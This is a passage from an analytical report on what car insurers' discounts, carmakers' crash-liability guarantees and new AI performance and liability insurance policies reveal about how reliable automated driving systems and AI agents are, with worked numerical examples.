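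In police reports from 17 states, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found fewer rear-end crashes among Rogues with ProPILOT, but the system may not be the cause. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with ProPILOT had 62% fewer rear-end crashes, while those with only emergency braking and a warning had 49% fewer. The apparent benefit of ProPILOT was the same on slow roads as on fast ones, even though drivers have little reason to use it on slow roads and its lane centring works below 37 mph only when there is a car ahead to follow.

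The differences were largest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. The headlights, or differences between the drivers, therefore probably explained some of the results. In a bulletin on the same Nissan system, HLDI similarly warned that although claims were lower for cars with lane centring, it might be premature to credit lane centring.

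These cars were between 5 and 11 years old by 2024, and newer systems may be much better. FSD can handle city streets, which the Nissan and BMW systems could not. The studies are still a good reason to ask what else differs between miles driven with a system on and miles driven with it off.

### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade, an American insurer, offers a much larger discount than most. In January 2026 it announced that it would charge Tesla owners about 50% less for each mile they drive with FSD on. The discount started in Arizona, with Oregon to follow in February. It expanded to Colorado in June (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*) and was also available in Indiana by the summer. Insurance Journal reports that Lemonade expects to cut its rates further as Tesla updates the software.

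The policy charges by the mile, and Tesla gives Lemonade car data that separate FSD miles from the rest. This solves the problem that HLDI had with cars whose systems were usually off. Lemonade can count claims on FSD miles alone, so it could eventually compare claim rates with and without FSD directly.

The discount might imply that expected losses fall by a larger percentage than the price. Suppose Lemonade normally charges 10 cents a mile, of which 6.5 cents pays for claims and 3.5 cents for expenses and profit. If the price falls to 5 cents and expenses and profit stay at 3.5 cents, only 1.5 cents is left for claims, a reduction of 77%. If expenses and profit shrink in proportion to the price, the reduction is 50%. Lemonade might also have accepted a thinner margin, in which case the reduction could be less than 50%.

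Tesla's own insurance company offers a discount of at most about 10% for using FSD, compared with Lemonade's 50%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Lemonade's discount applies only to FSD miles. A customer who uses FSD for half of their driving saves 25% on mileage charges, and less on the whole bill if there is also a fixed fee. Tesla's insurer also sets prices partly by how people drive, so some of the benefit may already be in its basic rates. Even so, Tesla has more data on FSD than anyone else and wants people to buy it, so its smaller discount is a reason not to treat Lemonade's 50% as a measurement of how much FSD reduces risk.

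### How much independent evidence the discount contains

Lemonade's public explanations differ on how it arrived at its 50% discount. When the discount began, its president, Shai Wininger, said that Teslas using FSD "are involved in far fewer accidents", according to Carrier Management (2026). He told Reuters that Lemonade had used its own data as well as Tesla's. But Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to state legislators that July, gives only Tesla's data under the heading "The Data". Tesla had reported about 50% fewer crashes when customers used the system, a reduction the same size as the discount.

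Lemonade would have needed a lot of driving data to confirm Tesla's figure independently. At the human rate of 3.26 property damage claims per million miles in the first Swiss Re study, about 5 million miles would be expected to produce 16 claims. If there were only eight claims over that distance with FSD, that would be just enough to rule out FSD having made no difference. To show that the reduction was between 40% and 60%, Lemonade would need about 60 million miles. Fewer miles would be enough if it included other kinds of claim or used data on near misses and hard braking, but those measures are less directly related to what it has to pay. Its own data may have been useful for checking Tesla's figure but not enough to replace it.

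Even if the 50% figure is correct, FSD might not be the cause. Suppose a driver covers equal distances on freeways and in the city. Without assistance, the driver would have two claims per million miles on freeways and six in the city, for an average of four. If the driver now uses FSD only on freeways, and it is as safe as the driver was, FSD miles will have two claims per million, half the driver's old average. An insurer could charge half price for those miles and cover its costs on them, even though FSD had not prevented any crashes. It would also have to raise the price of the remaining miles by half, because they are now all in the city. A fair test would compare FSD with human driving on the same roads, at similar times and in similar weather.

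The human supervisor matters at least as much. If FSD alone would cause 20 claims per million miles and an attentive driver prevents 18 of them, the insurer receives only two. Lemonade is right to base its price on this lower rate, because it insures the car and driver together. But the discount doesn't reveal whether the driver has to intervene often or hardly ever. Lemonade's presentation obscures this difference by calling Tesla's system a self-driving mode and stating that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. The best evidence for that statement comes from Waymo's driverless cars.

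The discount has a commercial purpose too. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes Lemonade as trying to profit from interest in the technology. Tesla owners who sign up also provide data that could help Lemonade set better prices later. A mistaken discount would cost the company little at first. If 10,000 customers each saved $300 a year and FSD made no difference to claims, Lemonade would lose $3 million a year, about 0.2% of the $1.55 billion in total premiums that Cueto (2026) reports in *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*. An insurer can afford to risk that much on evidence it considers promising but incomplete.

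State regulators had to approve the discount, which is some protection against a price with no justification. The documents insurers file to support their rates are often public and would be a better place than a press release to look for the data behind the 50% figure.

Lemonade's claims experience could eventually show whether the discount is justified, but its published results do not yet separate FSD miles. Cueto reports that the share of premiums Lemonade paid out in claims rose in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, which also insures homes and pets, so it is no evidence against the discount. A claims rate for FSD miles, compared with the same customers' own driving on similar roads, would be much more useful. So would a change in the discount after Lemonade has insured tens of millions of FSD miles, if its other prices stayed the same. Until then, the discount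 mostly reflects Tesla's own estimate, backed by a modest amount of Lemonade's money. Tesla takes on none of the cost of crashes under the arrangement, unlike carmakers that promise to pay when their systems are driving.

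## Carmakers that accept liability for crashes

The liability a carmaker takes on by promising to pay for its system's crashes depends largely on who is supposed to be watching the road. Engineers sort driving systems into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when an alert sounds. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within the conditions it is designed for. Drivers are normally liable for crashes at Level 2, and manufacturers are more exposed to liability at Levels 3 and 4.

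### Volvo's promise of 2015

In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in Washington that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes* reports that within days Google and Mercedes told a television programme that they would also accept liability if their technology was at fault.

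Volvo had no car with an autonomous mode on sale, so the promise cost it nothing at the time. The promise also had a political use because, according to Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving*, the speech was mainly a request for national rules that would make self-driving cars easier to test and sell.

Volvo's promise to accept "full liability" had limits. *Why You Shouldn't Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents* reports that Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, said the company would not take responsibility if a customer misused the technology or another road user caused the crash. That left crashes caused by Volvo's own mistakes, which courts would probably have made it pay for anyway. John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in the same article that the maker of a self-driving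 car was "already going to be squarely in the liability chain".

Volvo planned to provide 100 self-driving cars to customers in Gothenburg by 2017. It would train the drivers, keep the cars out of snow and retain the ability to switch the system off remotely. But in late 2017 it postponed the plan to 2021, and the first families received cars that they had to supervise. Volvo later announced an unsupervised motorway mode for its EX90, but began delivering the car in 2024 without it. The 2015 promise did not mean that the technology was nearly ready, since Volvo had still not delivered it to customers seven years after the original target.

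### Mercedes and Drive Pilot

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. The company's 2015 statement covered only crashes in which its technology was at fault. Smy likewise reports in *BYD to accept liability for accidents caused by its self-driving system* that Mercedes accepts responsibility for Level 3 collisions "in certain circumstances". Other articles omit the condition and report that Mercedes accepts full responsibility.

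The condition matters because a driver who ignored the alert to take over could still be liable. In Germany, the insurer of the car's registered keeper pays victims whether a person or a computer was driving, so they don't depend on the manufacturer's promise. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Drive Pilot worked only on suitable stretches of motorway, in dense traffic and reasonable weather, at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Mercedes raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph) in 2025. Crashes between cars moving slowly in the same direction are rarely severe, so the company's willingness to accept liability for them was little evidence of how well the system would drive at 130 km/h or on a city street.

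In January 2026, Mercedes announced that it was pausing Drive Pilot, citing limited benefit to customers and high cost. An outsider might suspect that the company had lost confidence in the system, but the commercial explanation is sufficient. Suppose the extra sensors and the backup steering and brakes add €4,000 to the cost of a car, crashes cost Mercedes another €40 over the car's life, and customers will pay only €3,000 for the feature. Mercedes loses €1,040 on each car. It would lose €1,000 if the system never crashed and €1,080 if it crashed twice as often, so the decision to stop selling it would be the same in every case. (These figures are invented.)

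A dangerous fault would also have affected the cars already on the road, but Mercedes did not announce a recall. It dropped the option from its revised S-Class, which saves the cost of the parts. Supply problems are a less convincing explanation. Luminar, which filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, had been developing laser sensors for later Mercedes models, but Drive Pilot used sensors from Valeo.

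The pause is therefore weak evidence about how Drive Pilot performed in traffic jams. It is somewhat better evidence that Mercedes could not yet, at a cost it would accept, offer Level 3 driving at higher speeds, where customers would have valued it more. Making the system reliable enough may have been part of that cost. Mercedes was meanwhile introducing a Level 2 system that leaves the driver responsible on city streets.

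### BYD's parking guarantee

On 9 July 2025, BYD, China's largest carmaker, promised to pay for accidents that its cars cause while parking themselves in China. The company said its parking system had reached the equivalent of Level 4. According to VnExpress' *China's BYD pledges full coverage for damage from EV autonomous parking system*, BYD pays for repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries if its car is at fault. Owners contact BYD instead of making an insurance claim. There is no payout limit, and the promise also covers second-hand buyers. *比亚迪全球首创智驾双兜底 真敢赔!*, a promotional article by 汽车显微镜 (2026), adds that the cover lasts for the life of the car.

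BYD seems to have based the decision on private data, as a forecaster would hope. According to Deep News' *Li Yunfei* (2025), some staff wanted to limit the guarantee to cars that had received a forthcoming software update. The engineers then showed the chairman, Wang Chuanfu, internal figures that put the probability of a parking accident below one in a million, and he extended the guarantee to every existing car. The account comes from BYD's head of public relations and doesn't specify whether the probability is per parking manoeuvre.

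BYD's parking guarantee would have cost it very little if only one manoeuvre in a million caused an accident. BYD had just over a million cars with the system, so if each parked itself once a day, there would be about 365 accidents a year. At 5,000 yuan ($700) each, they would cost about 1.8 million yuan, or less than 2 yuan per car a year. If accidents were a hundred times as common, the cost would still be only about 180 yuan ($25) per car, which BYD could have treated as advertising. The guarantee is therefore good evidence that the system wasn't hitting things constantly, but it can't confirm the figure of one in a million.

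### BYD's urban driving guarantee

BYD made a riskier promise on 28 May 2026, saying it would pay for crashes in China while its cars are using Urban Navigate on Autopilot, which follows a route through city streets, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Wang called this a sign of "absolute confidence" in the technology, according to newmobility.news' *BYD pays out if its ADAS systems fail* (2026).

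The urban system is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it and remains legally responsible. The opinion article *从兜底智驾开始，车圈“拼命”局已开* (互联网评论官号, 2026) cites a case confirming this, which China's highest court issued as guidance in February 2026. BYD is therefore offering to bear losses that would otherwise fall on drivers and their insurers, which makes this a much clearer case of voluntarily accepting liability than Volvo's. But as with Lemonade's discount, the losses depend on the driver as well as the software.

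BYD (2026) limits the guarantee to one year and to accidents for which its car is legally liable. The driver must also have been using the system "in compliance with regulations". The insurance trade publication 慧保天下 (2026), in *比亚迪免费、无上限兜底智驾高阶功能风险*, gives more detailed rules:

- The cover follows the car, whoever owns or drives it, but excludes commercial vehicles.
- It applies to new cars bought before 28 May 2027 and to older ones after a software update, if they have version A or B of BYD's God's Eye system.
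- It excludes motorway navigation and adaptive cruise control.
- It has no payout limit, and a claim doesn't raise the owner's insurance premium.

Drivers must also complete training and pass a test in BYD's app. The guarantee does not protect them from criminal charges or points on their licence, as Gasgoo's *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent* notes.

The biggest weakness is that BYD's own technical department decides whether an accident qualifies. 慧保天下 points out that no outside body supervises these decisions and that BYD has not published its criteria. The publication expects disputes over crashes in which the system switches off at the last moment or the driver intervenes. The wording of the promise also varies. BYD's English announcement refers to accidents that happen while the system is in use, but 快科技's *比亚迪解释什么才是真兜底* (2026) reports a promise to pay for accidents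 that assisted driving causes. If a driver grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist and hits a parked car, BYD might owe the money under the first wording but not the second.

The first published claim followed a crash in Shenzhen on 29 May, the day after the announcement, when a Denza, from BYD's premium brand, ran into the vehicle ahead. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the system took no emergency action and that the driver braked only as the cars hit. BYD accepted the claim within 24 hours and agreed to pay for everything, including the car's protective film. This shows BYD was willing to pay for a minor crash while the launch was in the news. To learn how often the system crashes, or how BYD treats expensive claims, a forecaster would need the number of claims accepted and refused, the amounts paid and the distance driven with the system on.

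BYD's announcement does not provide those figures. In it, BYD attributes its confidence to a fleet of 3.15 million cars that together record more than 200 million kilometres a day. That is about 63 kilometres per car, high enough that it probably includes all driving, not just driving with the urban system on. Many of the 3.15 million cars also aren't eligible. *跟进比亚迪，华为宣布兜底* (黄, 2026) reports that owners with the basic version, God's Eye C, must first pay 12,000 yuan ($1,670) for an upgrade.

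BYD raised the price of the upgrade by 2,100 yuan, from 9,900 yuan. It blamed the price of memory chips, but the increase could also pay for a good deal of liability. In April 2025, XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, was selling a year's cover for assisted driving for 239 yuan (Caixin Global, 2025). BYD's cover should cost more to provide because it has no limit, while XPeng's was limited to 1 million yuan. But even if BYD's cover cost five times as much, the price increase would more than pay for it.

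BYD also had a strong commercial motive. BYD's sales in China had fallen for eight months in a row, according to newmobility.news. Wang said the main obstacle to assisted driving was that people didn't dare use it, so he may have introduced the guarantee mainly to get more people to use it.

### When a guarantee changes how people use the system

BYD's guarantee may already have increased the use of automated parking. BYD says that use rose from 21% to 93% after it introduced the guarantee, while the accident rate stayed close to zero. China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026) and several other articles repeat BYD's figures without explaining whether 93% is the share of owners who have ever tried the feature or the share of parking manoeuvres it performs. All of the figures come from BYD, which was also preparing its largest software update at the time,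 and that could account for some of the increase.

A change this large would make the failure record hard to interpret. Suppose a fleet parks 100 million times a year, and the system performs 21% of those manoeuvres before the guarantee and 93% afterwards. At one accident per million manoeuvres, the accidents it causes rise from 21 to 93 a year, although it is just as reliable.

The rate per manoeuvre can change too. Perhaps people once used the system only in easy spaces and now trust it in narrow garages, where it causes three accidents per million manoeuvres. The additional 72 million manoeuvres then cause 216 accidents, which brings the total to 237, or about 2.5 per million, even though the software has not changed. The rate could also fall if the new users mostly park in wide, empty spaces. Owners may also start to report small scratches that they would once have ignored, because BYD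 now repairs them for free.

汽车显微镜 describes the parking guarantee as a virtuous circle in which more use produced more data, better software and an accident rate that fell almost to zero. More data may well have helped, but BYD's engineers had already put the probability of an accident below one in a million before the guarantee began, so the near-zero rate afterwards is not evidence that the rate fell. The same article says that daily users of the urban system rose by 50% within three days of the second guarantee. Urban crash figures from before and after May 2026 would therefore cover different groups of drivers, even if the software were identical.

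A guarantee for a Level 2 system may also make drivers less careful. BYD's requirement of compliant use is partly a defence against this, but it also means that BYD's payouts may exclude crashes caused by inattention.

### How BYD's rivals responded

慧保天下 counted at least 12 Chinese carmakers that had offered some protection for assisted driving, with limits of up to 6 million yuan. Customers generally had to pay for it, though often only after a free first year. Some of these products involve an insurer, which reduces the carmaker's share of the loss but gives an outside company a reason to check how safe the system is.

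The most important response to BYD came from Yinwang, the company that sells Huawei's driving system to carmakers. On 22 June 2026 it extended its parking guarantee to assisted driving in cities and on motorways. According to 互联网评论官号, city driving was not included, but 黄, reporting Yinwang's announcement, writes that it was. Existing customers would get one year of cover, and people who bought the advanced package from 1 July would get up to three. Buyers would also pay about 15,000 yuan for the package after subsidies, up from 12,000.

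| Promise | What the company pays for | Where and how long | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, October 2015 | Crashes caused by its own technology | No car on sale | Autonomous mode; no snow in the planned trial |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, from 2022 | Crashes in which its technology is at fault | Germany, California and Nevada; paused in January 2026 | Dense motorway traffic, up to 60 km/h and later 95 km/h in Germany |
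| XPeng, April 2025 | Losses up to 1 million yuan | China; 239 yuan a year | Assisted driving |
| BYD parking, July 2025 | All losses for which the car is liable | China; reportedly the life of the car | Automated parking |
| BYD urban, May 2026 | All direct losses for which the car is liable | China; one year | Compliant use on city streets; no commercial vehicles |
| Yinwang (Huawei), June 2026 | Injury and damage, up to a limit | China; one to three years | Parking, city and motorway driving |

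BYD's offer has the most generous payout, but Yinwang's covers more kinds of road and can last longer, so it is unclear which company is more confident. Yinwang responded within 25 days of BYD's announcement, which suggests that competition influenced its decision, since its system is unlikely to have become much more reliable in that time. However, Yinwang may have had good data all along and seen no need to offer a guarantee until a rival did.

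Chinese insurers may soon provide better evidence. According to 慧保天下, Beijing's financial regulator has started work on insurance for cars from Level 2 to Level 4. The insurer would pay first and then recover money from whoever was responsible, and independent experts would determine the cause of each crash. If insurers published those findings with the distances driven, outsiders could compare carmakers without relying on the companies' judgements of their own products.

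### Tesla and the Miami judgment

Tesla takes the opposite position from BYD. Browne Jacobson's *BYD takes on crash liability for God's Eye*, a law firm's briefing for insurers, notes that Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and control even when Full Self-Driving is on. BMW and Hyundai treat their driver-assistance systems the same way. This is the usual position at Level 2, so it is not evidence that Tesla's system is worse than others, though Tesla has passed up a chance to back its safety figures with money.

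On 1 August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and ordered it to pay damages. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

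Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's third was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla's total is $243 million, which Browne Jacobson mistakenly gives as £243 million.

The trial judge upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general and several business groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The appeal was still pending that month, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and the higher court could still reduce or overturn the award.

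The $243 million does not provide a failure rate, because it concerns a single crash and more than four-fifths of it is punishment for Tesla's conduct. The two sides also disagreed about what had failed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and should have restricted where it worked, monitored the driver with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

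BYD's guarantee would probably not have covered this crash, even on a city street in China, because a driver looking for a phone on the floor is not using the system as required. A carmaker that accepts liability in advance can exclude the drivers most likely to crash. Tesla had promised nothing, but it could not exclude McGee's crash from the liability that the court imposed. The difference in cost between BYD's promise and Tesla's refusal is therefore smaller than it seems, at least where courts will hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable misuse.

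Tesla has since settled other cases, which deprives outsiders of evidence. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. The terms are confidential. A company might settle because it expects to lose, or because it expects to win but another large award would cost far more than the settlement.

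### Liability that companies cannot refuse

The law is moving some of these costs to manufacturers whether or not they volunteer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. The Act doesn't shift responsibility for Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise. The government is still writing the detailed rules.

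The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and covers far more than cars. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury or damage without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to avoid this liability. Victims must still show that the product was defective, although courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

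A company that accepts liability under such laws reveals little about its product, because its competitors must accept it too. Suppose each of a reliable carmaker's cars causes $200 a year in crash costs, each of an unreliable carmaker's causes $800, and a public promise to pay is worth $300 per car in extra sales. If the law leaves the whole cost with drivers, only the reliable company gains by making the promise. If the law already makes manufacturers pay 90% of the cost, the promise costs the reliable company only another $20 per car and the unreliable one another $80, so both will make it. Volvo's promise was therefore weak evidence even before the company missed its target.

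A voluntary promise can still be evidence of reliability if it goes beyond what the law requires. In Europe, a carmaker could offer to pay for every crash its system causes without asking the victim to show a defect. Carmakers can exceed their legal obligations by more at Level 2, because drivers still bear most of the cost.

A company's decision to sell its system is better evidence of reliability where liability is compulsory. If each company in the example earns $500 per car before crash costs, the reliable one keeps $300 and the weak one loses $300. The weak company should stay out of the market, or restrict its system to roads and speeds at which it crashes less. A forecaster could therefore watch which companies apply to sell self-driving cars in Britain, and whether they later expand the conditions in which the cars can drive themselves. A withdrawal would be harder to interpret, because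 expensive sensors or low demand could also reduce profits, as seems to have happened with Drive Pilot.

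## Insurance and guarantees sold for AI software

Software companies rarely make promises as broad as BYD's. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often refuse in their contracts to pay for the wider losses an agent causes, so the customer bears them. Insurers now sell cover for some of those losses. Performance guarantees pay if an AI system does worse than its seller promised, and liability policies pay if somebody sues over what the system did. What a forecaster can learn from the price depends on exactly what triggers a payment.

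### Munich Re's performance guarantees

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, issued its first AI policy in 2018 for a model that detects fraud, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It sells three forms of AI cover under the name aiSure. One backs a guarantee that an AI company gives its customers, another covers a business for losses from AI it uses itself, and the third covers lawsuits, for example over a hiring model that discriminates.

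The first form works much like a warranty. In Munich Re's example, a company guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re pays for any it misses. Carrier Management described a similar guarantee in 2022 from TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric car batteries. Data Science Conversations, a podcast, mentions a 99.9% guarantee for card fraud prevention and a 100% guarantee for finding faults in solar panels. A model with a 100% guarantee can still miss faults, but the customer has a claim whenever it does. An outsider would need to know the guarantee's price to work out how often Munich Re expects the model to miss one.

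Some policies base payouts on how the AI performs compared with people. In one of Munich Re's examples, a bank replaces its property valuers with its own model, and the policy pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. The premium would then depend on how often the model does worse than a person, so a model that made the same mistakes as the valuers could be cheap to insure.

Mosaic, another insurer, underwrites a version of aiSure with limits of up to 15 million euros or dollars. The policy pays only if the model misses an accuracy target, which Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette differs for each risk. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* explains that the policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to the customer's other policies.

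To price a guarantee, Munich Re looks for weaknesses in how the company built and monitors the model, then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The premium depends on the model's stability as well as its quality, so a model that makes fewer errors on average can cost more to insure. Suppose two companies each guarantee that their fraud detector's error rate will stay below 2% every month. The first model averages 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The second averages 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If monthly results follow a normal distribution, the first model's error rate exceeds 2% in 0.6% of months and the second's in 2.3%, so the second should cost almost four times as much to insure.

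Past performance is also a poor guide if the model's work changes. A presentation by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describes two ways this can happen. The inputs may change, as when a fraud detector trained on shop purchases starts to receive mostly online orders. The right answer may also change for inputs that look the same, as when thieves learn to imitate ordinary customers.

### Armilla's warranty and liability policies

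Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, tests AI systems and sells cover against their failure. *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), from the broker One80 Intermediaries, gives unusually complete terms for an early Armilla product. The warranty insured the customer who bought the AI model. If the model performed worse than it had in Armilla's assessment and the seller did not fix it in the time allowed, the customer would get back up to one year's cost of the model. There was no deductible, and the premium was 3% to 5% of the subscription.

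On a $100,000 subscription, the customer would pay $3,000 to $5,000 for a refund of up to $100,000. If 35% of the premium went to expenses and profit and every claim was for the full amount, the warranty would break even when 2.0% to 3.3% of customers claimed. Public terms rarely imply a probability for AI software, but this one is hard to use because the warranty excluded some of the main reasons software goes wrong after a successful test. It did not apply if the customer's data was missing, inaccurate or misleading compared with the data Armilla had tested, if the seller changed the model in a way that affected performance, if the system was unavailable, or if someone attacked it.

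The assessment cost another $10,000 to $20,000, though customers of the same model could share it. For a single $100,000 subscription, testing the model cost at least twice as much as insuring it. Armilla's rate for the riskiest product it accepted would have been at most 1.67 times its rate for the safest. The accepted products may have differed that little in risk. If they differed more, Armilla's decision to accept or reject a model was better evidence of its risk than the price.

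In April 2025, Armilla launched a liability policy that covers legal costs and damages when AI underperforms (Armilla, 2025). Armilla is a coverholder at Lloyd's, which means it issues policies on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, who bear the losses. The policy pays only if the system performs below initial expectations, for instance by giving correct information 85% of the time after starting at 95%, so one mistake would not trigger a payment, according to a Financial Times report that Armilla reprinted, *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (Armilla, 2025).

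Suppose three chatbots each answer 100,000 questions. The first stays at 95% accuracy and gives 5,000 wrong answers, and the policy pays nothing. The second falls from 95% to 85% and gives 15,000 wrong answers at the lower rate, which could trigger a payment. The third also gives 15,000 wrong answers, but the policy pays nothing because its accuracy was already 85% when Armilla assessed it. A premium for this cover therefore mainly reflects the chance that a system will get worse. The underwriters did set some minimum standard. Chaucer, one of the Lloyd's insurers involved, said it would not cover systems it considered excessively prone to breakdown.

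The cover has since broadened. Armilla (2026) raised the limit to $25 million per organisation in January and added explicit protection for agents that make wrong decisions or misuse tools. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* also gives a limit of $5 million per model and names Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex as backers. In one of its examples, the insurance pays after a purchasing agent falls below an agreed level of order accuracy. In another, it pays after a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy and customers sue, with no accuracy level mentioned. A forecaster would need the wording of each policy to know which trigger applies and interpret the price.

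Chaucer and Armilla also sell a package that combines AI liability cover with cyber insurance. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports that the package sets out in advance how the two policies respond when a loss involves both. This could make AI claims easier to count than the NotPetya losses, which were spread across many kinds of policy.

### AIUC's certificate and policy

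Insurance Journal reported the public launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in July 2025. One of the company's employees is lead author on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. AIUC bases its insurance on certification to its own standard, AIUC-1, which has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An outside auditor checks the controls, and testers try to make the agent fail. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* adds that a certificate lasts 12 months and that the agent must pass new technical tests every quarter.

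ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, bought the first policy backed by the standard. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, lists data leaks, unauthorised advice and false answers that cause financial loss among the risks covered. At its launch, AIUC advertised cover for losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs did not announce the premium or limit of its policy.

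Kvist says traditional insurers hold the risk. Mindgard names Beazley as one of these insurers, and says AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn more if claims are low. AIUC would therefore lose something from bad underwriting, but much less than the insurers would. Kvist also expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, so its early premiums may be too low for the risk.

The certificate also does not fully cover the agents that customers build on ElevenLabs' platform. The company says these agents start up to 75% of the way towards certification. The rest depends on the customer, whose instructions, data and permissions can cause failures that tests of the platform would not find.

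### Newer policies for agents and small businesses

Other companies have since entered the market. Testudo offers up to $10 million of liability cover, with Lloyd's taking the risk, according to AI Standard of Care. Its chief executive told S&P Global that Testudo wanted to be early in the market. Harbor, founded by four Stanford classmates, is developing insurance for AI agents (Sellers, 2026, *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*).

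HSB, a subsidiary of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small American businesses in March 2026, according to Insure Your Agent. Cowbell followed in November with an AI agent liability policy for small firms. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as cover for losses that fall outside standard policies as insurers add AI exclusions.

Small-business policies may be the weakest evidence of whether a particular AI system is reliable. If a bakery pays $500 a year to insure its chatbot, the insurer cannot spend $10,000 testing it. Trout and colleagues expect hands-on underwriting to be too burdensome for many customers, and suggest automated checks like those that cyber insurers use. Until such checks exist, the insurer is more likely to set the price by the size and type of business, so the bakery's premium would not depend on how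 good its chatbot is.

| Product | What triggers payment | Highest limit | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | The model misses an accuracy target set for that risk | €15 million | Mosaic, as underwriter |
| Armilla warranty, 2024 terms | The model does worse than in Armilla's assessment | One year's cost of the model | Armilla's insurance backers |
| Armilla liability policy, 2026 | Others claim for losses from AI errors, in some cases only if accuracy falls below an agreed level | $25 million; $5 million per model | Lloyd's underwriters |
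| AIUC policy | Losses from risks the customer selects, such as false answers or data leaks | $50 million advertised | Partner insurers |
| Testudo | Others make AI liability claims | $10 million | Lloyd's underwriters |

As with the first nuclear policies, the limits show how much money underwriters will risk, not how reliable they think the systems are.

### How to price a risk without claims

For AI agents with no claims history, Trout and colleagues propose building the price from other evidence, and give a schematic formula:

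*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × correlated loss) / (1 − profit margin)*

The first three terms give the expected loss, the next three adjust it, and the division adds profit. The next example applies each step to the shop whose agent answers customers and issues refunds, again with invented figures.

1. *Severity* is the average cost of a failure. The insurer looks at what similar mistakes cost when employees make them, and uses red teaming to see how bad a failure could get. It settles on $4,000.
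2. *Probability* comes from tests that imitate the agent's work. The agent makes three costly mistakes in 30,000 simulated conversations, or one in 10,000.
3. *Exposure* is how much the shop uses the agent. It expects a million conversations in the year, so the expected loss is $400,000.
4. *System* adjusts for design features that affect risk. The shop's software blocks large refunds whatever the agent decides, so the insurer multiplies by 0.8.
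5. *Sector* reflects the kind of business. An error in retail usually does less damage than one in finance, so the insurer multiplies by 0.9.
6. *Correlated loss* allows for a fault that hits many customers at once. The insurer multiplies by 1.25, which brings the total to $360,000.

With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $360,000 divided by 0.9, or $400,000.

The insurer is least sure of the probability. Three mistakes are consistent with a true average of anything from 0.6 to 8.8 per 30,000 conversations, so the same method could have produced a premium of $80,000 or $1.2 million. The adjustments rest largely on judgement. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. AI insurers have no comparable record of which safeguards prevent claims. They could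 also count a safeguard twice. If the block on large refunds was active during the tests, it had already reduced the number of costly mistakes, so adjusting the premium for it as well would double its effect. The formula also has no separate term for expenses, which a real insurer would have to add.

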